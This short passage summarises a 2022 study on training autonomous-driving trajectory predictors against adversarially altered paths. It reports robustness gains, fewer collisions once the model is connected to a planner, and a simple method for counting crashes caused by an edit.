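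Better predictions under attack can also prevent accidents. In *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained a model on altered paths, which improved its performance on such paths by 46% but worsened it on ordinary ones by 3%. When the retrained model was connected to a planner, there were significantly fewer collisions and departures from the road. To measure such effects, a tester should run the planner on every scene with and without the edit, and count the crashes that happen only with the edit.
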